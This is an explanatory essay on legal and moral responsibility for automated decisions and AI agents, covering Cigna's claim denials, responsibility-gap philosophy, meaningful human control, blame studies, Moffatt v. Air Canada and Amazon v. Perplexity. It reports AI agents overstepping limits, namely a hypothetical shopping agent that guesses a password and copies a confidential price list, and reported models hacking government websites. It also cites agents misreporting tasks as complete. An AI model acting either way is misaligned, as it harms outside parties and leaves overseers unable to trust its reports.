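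The ICO's draft guidance on AI and automated decisions is not final. The ICO opened a consultation on the draft in March, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls the guidance "forthcoming". The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, to help prepare the code, the ICO gave companies until that date to submit evidence on AI agents, including who is legally responsible for the data they use.

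### Cigna's doctors

American law has no general rule like Article 22, but patients have brought a similar dispute to court. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, software that the health insurer Cigna used to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could deny a whole batch at once. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, compared with about a minute for each foreclosure paper that Jeffrey Stephan swore to.

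In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, alleging that it had promised them a doctor's judgement but used an algorithm instead. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It added that the review took place after treatment and so could not deny anyone care. This last point is fair, but the patient may still have to pay for the treatment.

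In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. The health plan's terms required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret those terms. Drozd held that the patients had plausibly alleged an abuse of that discretion, because letting an algorithm decide conflicted with the plan's wording. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he did not have to find out how the doctors had actually worked.

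Cigna's best argument may be that its doctors had already made the medical judgement. Once a doctor has concluded that a certain test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, repeating that judgement 10,000 times would waste time. This argument would be persuasive if the plan had promised only that doctors would write the rules, but it is much weaker if the plan promised that a doctor would decide whether a particular patient needed the test, since the reason to ask a doctor is to catch exceptions.

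### Bound by an output that nobody decided on

State Farm had to honour a reinstatement notice that its computer issued to Alfred Bockhorst, even though nobody there had meant to cover his accident, but the Australian Taxation Office did not have to honour its letter to Pintarich. Each organisation had sent a clear document through its own mistake.

The best explanation for the difference is that companies and officials get their power from different sources. A company can bind itself in almost any way it likes, and under contract law its obligations depend mostly on how its conduct looks to the other side. An official has only the powers that legislation grants, often on conditions, and other taxpayers bear the cost if the official gives money away by accident. These are reasons to be more careful about binding governments, but poor reasons to make the citizen bear the whole cost of a letter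 the government sent unread. If Pintarich had brought an estoppel claim in time, a court could have considered his reliance on the letter.

Data protection law and the Cigna plan require human involvement for the benefit of the person affected. The organisation therefore argues that a human decided. If a court disagrees, the organisation may have to do more for that person. Uber had to explain its decisions to its drivers, and Cigna may have to reconsider claims. In *Pintarich*, the organisation instead argued that no human had decided.

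The Australian rule favours the tax office in practice, although a taxpayer who receives a refusal in a computer-generated letter that no officer read could also argue that nobody had decided. The office knows what its officers were thinking, while the taxpayer may have to sue to find out. The taxpayer also has less to gain. The office kept its claim to the interest, whereas a taxpayer who proved that a refusal was no decision would win only a proper decision, which could be another refusal.

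One click can bind a firm to a contract and still leave other decisions legally automated. Suppose the office manager's firm is in Britain and she asks her AI agent to fill a vacancy. The agent scores 200 applicants and drafts one job offer and 199 rejections. She presses "confirm" without opening any of them. If the successful applicant accepts, the firm very probably has a new employee, because under contract law it doesn't matter whether she read the offer. But she has only rubber-stamped the rejections, and the regulator, the ICO, contrasts rubber-stamping with real influence in *Meaningful human involvement*. The 199 rejected applicants can therefore treat the rejections as automated decisions, contest them and ask for a person to look at their applications.

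## Whom people blame, and whom philosophers hold responsible, for a supervised machine

The office manager who rejected 199 applicants with one click was careless, so the applicants know whom to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine does harm even though everyone who built, configured and supervised it took reasonable care. A court may still find somebody liable, as the New Jersey judges did when Milton Packin's car exceeded the speed limit after he had set the cruise control to stay within it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible in such a case, and psychologists have studied whom ordinary people blame.

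### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
3. So the maker and the operator are not responsible for that behaviour.
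4. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility leave open. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if a weapon acting on its own does something that would be a war crime, holding the weapon responsible makes no sense, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.

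Many legal rules require neither control nor foresight, so Matthias's claim that the maker or operator cannot be "morally responsible or liable" is too strong as a statement of law. A firm can owe the price of chairs that nobody decided to buy, and under UNCITRAL's article 7 an unexpected order is still attributed to whoever was using the system.

The moral claim is more plausible, but it depends on what a person has to foresee. Someone who leaves a toddler alone in a kitchen cannot predict which cupboard the child will open, but is still responsible if the child drinks bleach. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* similarly said that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details. Most harm from AI agents is probably of a foreseeable type, such as buying too much or sending a file to the wrong person. This does not settle cases in which nobody could have foreseen even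 the type of harm, or in which people foresaw it and took every reasonable precaution.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on groups of people and AI agents working together, calls Matthias's position fatalist and contrasts it with the deflationist view that existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. Oimann and Tollon (2024) complain that people in this debate often talk past each other because they do not state what they assume responsibility is. That seems right, since a person can deserve blame, owe an explanation or have a duty to put things right, and these do not always go together.

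*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether certain people could take responsibility for harm just by saying that they do. This would resemble ratification, but for moral responsibility. A manager could presumably take on a duty to explain or repair the harm this way, but if she had been careful, accepting responsibility could not make her careless.

### The lorry driver who did nothing wrong

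In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener thinks that the usual problem is too many responsible people, not too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which people have when others can properly ask them to give reasons for what they did. He proposes that people are answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused it and their activity obliged them to guard against that type of harm.

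Kiener's main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver still owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented it. A driver who dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect the parents.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something remains when a person fails to do it. Parents who cannot take their children to the beach today have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, a driver who has failed to keep a child safe should do the next best thing, which includes answering for his part. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but says it is not a conclusive argument.

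Several people can be answerable for one crash. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed a self-driving car's software to speed up on clear roads, and it misclassifies a brief gap in the fog as clear conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids, which it would not have done without both the software's error and the tyres. Carol and Dan are both answerable, although whoever contributed more may have the stronger duty to explain. But if Carol had only designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she would not be answerable, because she would not have caused the crash.

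This answers Matthias only in part. His argument is most convincing when applied to blame, and Kiener agrees that the lorry driver deserves none. A gap in blame therefore remains, though it is not obviously a problem, because if everybody was careful, perhaps nobody should be blamed. The manager whose well-tested template ordered 40 chairs because of a hidden error in the staff list is in much the same position as the lorry driver. She should explain to her employer what happened, but her employer has no good reason to reproach her.

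### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons demanded "meaningful human control" over them, and many governments agreed before anyone had defined it precisely. The phrase resembles the British data protection test of "meaningful human involvement", but the two have different origins and give different results.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for such control. It adapts them from a theory of free will in which people control an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the machine as part of that process.

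The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if things were different. One image classifier distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

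The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that using it properly is the commanders' job, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this creates a responsibility gap.

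A person can have control in this sense and still behave badly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason. A person can also have control without being close to the action when it happens. Being close is not enough either, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control.

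### Tracking and tracing under the four forms of supervision

Live direction usually meets both conditions. If the manager changes her mind about the chairs, the order changes. She also knows what the software does and that people will treat the order as hers. But a person can control every step and still have few options. Yodel's telephone operators pressed all the buttons, but they had to press them in the sequence a script set, so they could hardly adapt the calls to Robert Braver's questions, whatever they thought of them. Those calls mostly tracked the reasons of whoever wrote the script.

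A person's responsibility for what they approve depends largely on whether they would have refused a bad proposal. A Cigna doctor who denied a claim every 1.2 seconds would probably have denied almost anything in the batch. The denials may still have tracked the reasons of whoever wrote the list of accepted tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count this toward meaningful human control, because the reasons can be a designer's or a legislator's. On their account, a system can therefore be under such control even if the person who approves its decisions contributes nothing. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, by contrast, designing the system does not count as involvement in the decision.

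The weakness of a template is that it tracks only the reasons its writer had at the time. The manager's instruction to buy one chair for each name would still apply if somebody pasted the staff list ten times, although she would then have every reason to stop the purchases. Tracing is easy for a rule this simple because she understands exactly what it does. It is harder if she gives the rule to an AI agent in ordinary English and has no good way of knowing how the agent will interpret it in an unusual case.

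Monitoring can meet the tracking condition only if the person notices a problem and can stop it in time. Knight Capital's employees had excellent reasons to stop their software, but it kept trading for 45 minutes. Monitoring can also easily fail the tracing condition. Drivers who look away from a car that steers itself may know that the law holds them responsible but, like the commanders, overestimate what the machine can handle.

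These conditions are useful for finding faults in a whole system of people and machines, but less useful for deciding whether an act is the supervisor's own, because they are met if the right kind of person exists anywhere along the chain. If a grant requires a named employee to decide, she must meet that requirement herself, however well the software's designer understood the software.

### Setting the agenda beforehand

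*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with supervising AI agents as they work, using the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. If she approves every action, she loses most of the benefit of having the agent. If she only looks for patterns afterwards, she may find them too late. The agent might have a sensible reason for declining each meeting but still turn away mostly students over a week, because students tend to ask at short notice.

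They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the situations in which it must hand control back to her. She then reads the records regularly and revises the agenda. After the week of declined students, for instance, she might add that supervising students has priority over talking to journalists. In the terms used for the office chairs, this combines a template with regular inspection and, in cases she has chosen in advance, approval.

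Baum and colleagues use Kiener's idea of answerability to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the agent's agenda was reasonable and its supervisor inspected the results conscientiously, she owes an explanation to those the agent harmed but does not deserve blame. If she was careless, she may deserve blame too. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the provider has to answer for that, and sometimes she and the provider both have to answer in full.

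The philosopher David Shoemaker would object to the first of these results. On his view, people answer only for what reflects their judgement, so someone whose agenda was faultless has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply that even if she had no chance to prevent the particular harm, she had an earlier opportunity to respond to the danger by taking precautions. This shows that she was involved, but a follower of Shoemaker could still ask why someone who used that opportunity well has anything to answer for. Kiener's point about disrespect to the victims is probably the better reply.

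Baum and colleagues raise several objections to their own framework. An agenda and a file of inspection records may look like control when nobody is exercising any. They concede that the framework makes this pretence easier to recognise but does not prevent it. The method also takes a lot of time and attention, which an employer may not provide. Luck matters too, because two equally careful people may write different agendas, only one of which covers the case that arises. They answer that luck affects how good an explanation the supervisor can give, but not whether she owes one.

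Two further difficulties seem more serious. Inspection relies on accurate records, but Baum and colleagues cite a test of live AI agents in which some reported tasks as complete when they were not. They accept that people who cannot oversee an agent properly should therefore put off using it for high-risk work. The account also covers only a single person supervising an agent for herself. It would need more work before it applied to several people who share the supervision, or to an institution that uses the agent, such as the firm that buys the chairs.

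### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who operate automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operators protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the filters that started the problem. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on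 human error in a front-page headline.

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. The wings met the oncoming air at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the readings and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which made the right action seem wrong. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them.

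Elish does not deny that these people made mistakes. She writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She objects that reporters and officials treated the last human error as the full explanation. Her claim is harder to test than it first appears, because critics can always disagree about how much the human error explains.

Elish herself gives one counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the software and the manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish explains that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. Her explanations are reasonable, but she arrived at them after the fact. With so few cases, it is hard to know whether Three Mile Island or the Therac-25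 is more typical.

A fairer test would keep the operator's mistake the same and vary how much control the operator had. Elish would have strong support if people blamed an operator with two seconds to react as harshly as one with a minute. It would count against her if people blamed operators less when they had less control, or if they blamed the machine just as much when a human was sitting beside it. Psychologists have tested whether a human's presence reduces the blame people give the machine.

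### Drivers and cars that both make a mistake

Awad et al. (2020) asked people in the United States about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to watch and intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was driving safely until the second driver steered into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100.

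When only one driver had made a mistake, people put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, a mistake added 64 points to a driver's blame rating. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the gap varied widely.

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
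| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The last study has the best sample and the smallest effect, a difference of 2.6 points out of 100. Its margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, so the difference is probably real, but it is small. Since the fourth and fifth studies used the same kind of article, the different samples may explain most of the drop. In this research, the evidence that people blame drivers much more than their cars comes from the smaller and less representative studies.

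The results closest to Elish's idea concern the machine. In the first study, a machine that was driving badly got 68 points when another machine was supposed to be watching it and 57 when a human was. In the second study, a fully automated car got about 76 points, and about 60 when a human was monitoring it. The machine's behaviour was the same, so the presence of a human who should have intervened apparently drew attention away from it. This supports part of Elish's argument, but the human's degree of control did not vary between the stories, so the results cannot show whether people blame someone who never had a real chance to act.

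In these studies, having only to watch also did little to reduce a person's blame. In the second study, whoever had the monitoring role was blamed about 7 points less than the main driver, but in the largest study there was no clear difference between the roles.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

When an AI advises a doctor, the roles are reversed, because the machine proposes a treatment and the doctor decides. Legal scholars had expected that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI would increase their risk of liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would view such decisions.

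Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant received one of four stories, in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and a doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every story, and participants judged whether the doctor was liable.

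Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. But they did not show the same favour to doctors who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care instead. In malpractice law, giving the care that other competent doctors would have given is normally a strong defence. The participants seem to have thought that a careful doctor should also take the AI's advice into account. If jurors think the same way, doctors will have a reason to go along with the AI even when they doubt it, and their approval will be a weaker check on it.

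In a related experiment reported in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues found that people were more inclined to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had spotted it than if the AI had missed it too. This makes sense, because an alert gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But if the tool raises many false alarms, its record will also include many warnings that the radiologist was right to ignore.

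### What a rating can say about a verdict

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too lenient with carmakers when the driver had also made a mistake, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed to correct for this. The Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. One verdict cannot refute the prediction, but it suggests jurors who hear detailed evidence about a car's design may not react like people who read a short description.

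The jury also had a different task from the participants. It had to divide 100 percent between McGee and Tesla, so a larger share for one meant a smaller share for the other. The participants rated each driver separately and could have given both of them 90. Kiener's view that several people can each be fully answerable fits separate ratings better, but a court dividing compensation needs shares that add up to 100 percent, however the jurors feel about the people involved.

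People also departed from the law when they blamed a machine less because a human was supposed to be watching it. Under product liability law, a user's carelessness does not make a design less defective. It can reduce the maker's share of the damages, though, and a jury may well confuse the question of defect with the question of damages.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. Participants knew that the crashes were imaginary and had not seen the news coverage and emotional detail that would surround a real death. It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a car. They may want the company punished, or they may mean only that the car caused the harm, as when a forest fire is blamed for driving people from their homes.

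A short story also supplies most of the facts that a court would have to find out. Participants read that a driver made a mistake, while lawyers in a real case might spend days arguing about whether the driver had time to react. A blame rating also does not show whose act people think it was. Someone could blame the manager for 40 unwanted chairs because she ignored the log, and still say that the software, not the manager, bought them.

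Awad and colleagues guess that their findings may carry over to other work that people share with machines, with complications in each field. AI agents are likely to bring several complications, because a purchase can involve a user, an employer, a developer and a shop with its own software. *The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across the people and AI systems involved. If that holds for AI agents, the public's view is closer to Kiener's than to Matthias's, and the person nearest the machine may share the blame with others.

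## Chatbots and AI agents before courts and legislatures, 2024 to 2026

A customer with a complaint has to choose whom to sue, while people in a survey can divide responsibility among a user, a developer and a machine. Jake Moffatt of British Columbia sued Air Canada after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund.

Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew to Toronto and back, and applied in time. Air Canada refused to pay. It admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but pointed out that he could have followed the link.

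In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and awarded him C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The case became famous for the argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but that wording came from the tribunal, not the airline. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) highlights the passage in which the tribunal member wrote that Air Canada had denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but had not explained why. He called the implied argument "remarkable" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The argument would have been no better if Moffatt had spoken to a human, since employers are often liable for what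 their staff tell customers.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and was made negligently, that he relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal found Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might be able to defend itself against the same claim, but having taken care would not help it if the chatbot had made a contract.

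The *Moffatt* decision does not bind any other court. In a message to fellow lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller, because Moffatt used the chatbot in the month when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than ChatGPT. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked.

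### Google's own words

A Munich court went further in a judgment dated 28 May 2026, holding Google liable for a false AI Overview, the summary Google displays above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the summary falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported the judgment on 12 June.

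German courts had long protected Google from direct liability for its ordinary search results, because those results point to what other people have written. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the judges' three reasons for not extending this protection to the summaries: they use their own words, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The third reason concerns the rule's consequences and has little bearing on whose words these were. The second is harder to rebut, because if no linked page contains the accusation, the publisher has no other author to sue.

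The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. A German court can make such an order without finding that the defendant was careless, so the case depended on whose statement it was. In *Moffatt*, by contrast, the airline's carelessness was part of the legal claim.

According to the magazine Security Management, the judges also denied the summaries the protection that German law gives to a person's opinions, because an algorithm produced them. This is consistent with treating the false sentence as Google's own statement in the publisher's complaint, since attributing a statement to a company is separate from requiring a human act before the statement is protected as opinion. The order is interim, and Google announced that it would appeal.

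### Who enters a shop when an AI agent browses

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can find and buy a product on Amazon after the user logs in and asks for it. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Comet did neither, leaving Amazon unable to tell the assistant's activity from a human customer's.

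Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, and a similar California law. The federal Act prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation to obtain information. Amazon's customers had permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had refused Perplexity permission. The court had to decide whether the customers or Perplexity were accessing Amazon's computers.

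Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that brought a person's social networks together, and Facebook users let it into their accounts. Facebook told Power to stop and tried to block it, but Power carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the ruling means a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their logins. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and turns up with a shotgun at the bank, which can refuse to let him in despite the friend's permission.

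On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney thought Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the full case. The Ninth Circuit cancelled it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking statute applies to AI agents. The judges held that when a user gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

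In the earlier case, Power's own computers connected to Facebook, whereas Comet is a browser on the user's computer. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Comet's assistant depends on instructions from a server as well as the user's direction. A user may ask only for toothpaste, and Perplexity's system then determines what to click.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, emphasized this when it supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that the judges had given too little weight to evidence of Perplexity's control. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the group also complained of "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does.

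The ruling fits the view that software is an instrument, since on that view a customer who shops through an assistant is still the one who enters the shop. If courts instead treated the assistant as Perplexity's representative, it would look more like the man with the borrowed key. But the judges ruled only on the facts before them, and many AI agents run entirely on their developers' computers. A developer whose servers log in to Amazon with the user's password is much closer to Power. It would be odd for the answer to depend on where the software runs, because the user may not notice any difference, but the word "access" in the statute could lead courts to that result.

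Being the visitor can also be a disadvantage for the user. If the office manager's AI agent ignores a shop's rules about AI agents, she has probably broken those rules herself, and the shop may close her account. Breaking the rules alone is unlikely to be a crime, because the judges in *Power Ventures* said that violating a website's terms of use is not enough to violate the hacking statute.

Yona, a writer for the legal website FindLaw, notes that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's assistant could therefore keep shopping on Amazon's site, although losing a preliminary injunction does not end a lawsuit.

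The dispute was about access to a website, not whether the purchases were legally binding. No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI agent's unreviewed purchase, payment or message counts as its user's own act, so the older statutes on automated contracts remain the best guide.

### A break-in that nobody asked for

Perplexity's users at least wanted the assistant to visit Amazon. Suppose instead that the office manager tells her AI agent one evening to find the lowest price for 40 chairs and says nothing about passwords. During the night, with nobody watching, the agent guesses the password of a supplier's employee, enters pages meant for staff and copies a confidential price list.

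AI companies have disclosed several cases of their most advanced models hacking into outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on 30 September 2026.

If a court extended the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to this case, it would treat the manager as the person who accessed the supplier's computer. But the statute covers only intentional access, and she intended her AI agent to look at prices that anyone could see. Neither she nor the developer intended the break-in. A prosecutor also cannot convict the firm by attributing an intention to the software, because the law does not treat the software as a person who can commit a crime. Michael Coscia, by contrast, could not claim that he lacked intent, because he had planned his decoy orders before his programs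 placed any.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet leave nobody liable under present law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators much the same about hacking law, whose intent requirement was written with human offenders in mind. He was more hopeful about civil claims, and thought state laws on negligence and similar wrongs could adapt to AI agents, as they had to earlier inventions.

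The manager's position would be worse if the agent had done the same thing a week earlier and she had read about it in the log but left the agent running. She might then have known what to expect. *Quoine* shows how a court can use what someone learned after setting up a program. A user could try to avoid such knowledge by never reading the log, but American criminal courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though ordinary inattention is not enough.

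### The defence that California has removed

The supplier may care more about compensation than about prosecution. In a California civil suit, *Civil Code section 1714.46* would bar both the firm and the developer from arguing that the AI agent "autonomously caused the harm". The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The rule took effect on 1 January 2026. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes it as narrow but targeted, and compares it with a 1979 IBM maxim that computers cannot be held accountable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316*, lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

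Defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The firm could therefore argue that nobody would expect a shopping assistant to guess passwords. This is close to the forbidden plea of autonomy, which would excuse the firm however well known the danger was. But the supplier can answer a plea of unforeseeability with evidence, such as a warning from the developer that its model sometimes guesses passwords when a login page blocks it.

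The section also does not make anybody liable. The supplier would still have to prove its case under another rule, such as California's general duty to take ordinary care. If the firm and the developer had both been careful, the supplier might recover nothing, even though neither could blame the software. The gap that Matthias described would therefore remain.

### The FTC chairman and his earlier dissent

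Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, took a similar position at the federal level in September 2026. He said that businesses that use AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

Ferguson's position is well supported for deceptive business practices, because the FTC generally does not need to prove that a company meant to deceive. If a hotel chain's chatbot misled guests about refunds, it would not matter that no employee knew. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* contrasts this with hacking law, which may not extend as far.

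Zweifel-Keegan also recalls that Ferguson sounded more cautious two years earlier, as an ordinary commissioner. When the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, Ferguson dissented. He objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for the possibility that other people might use it to deceive. The two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas a company that gives an AI agent a job is using the tool itself. Neither position shows what Ferguson would do about a developer whose agent misbehaves although its user asked for nothing improper.

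### Bills that would make somebody answer

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of the hearing. It would amend the hacking statute to cover both operators and developers of AI agents, with criminal and civil liability.

Hawley described operators as liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news summary from Taiwan, gives a narrower version, under which operators are liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. People are usually reckless if they see a serious risk and take it anyway, which the office manager might have done if she had read about earlier break-ins by the same product. It would be much harder to show that she knew her own agent would do it. If this was the first such incident she had heard of, she would probably escape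 liability under either version.

Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or should have known, could hack. The makers of today's strongest models can hardly deny knowing what those models can do, so most cases would be about the safeguards. Murphy wants company executives to face prison in some cases. Defence lawyers would no doubt object that "should have known" is a test of carelessness, which legislators seldom treat as enough for a serious crime.

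Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, went further on compensation in her draft CLAIM Act, which *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties, such as the chair supplier, to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Ohm had recommended this kind of strict liability to the senators.

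Under Trahan's draft, the supplier would not need to work out what the developer knew or whether its safeguards were good enough. The developer is also better placed than the manager to make the next version safer and to spread the cost of accidents over its customers. But it cannot see what every customer asks for. If developers also had to pay for harm caused by careless users, they would probably want much closer control over how people use their agents or withdraw them from risky work.

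An earlier proposal from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin gives more weight to the distinction between makers and users. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, says that a company deploying an AI system can become liable if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The manager did neither when she asked for a low price, so a claim under this bill would mainly concern the developer.

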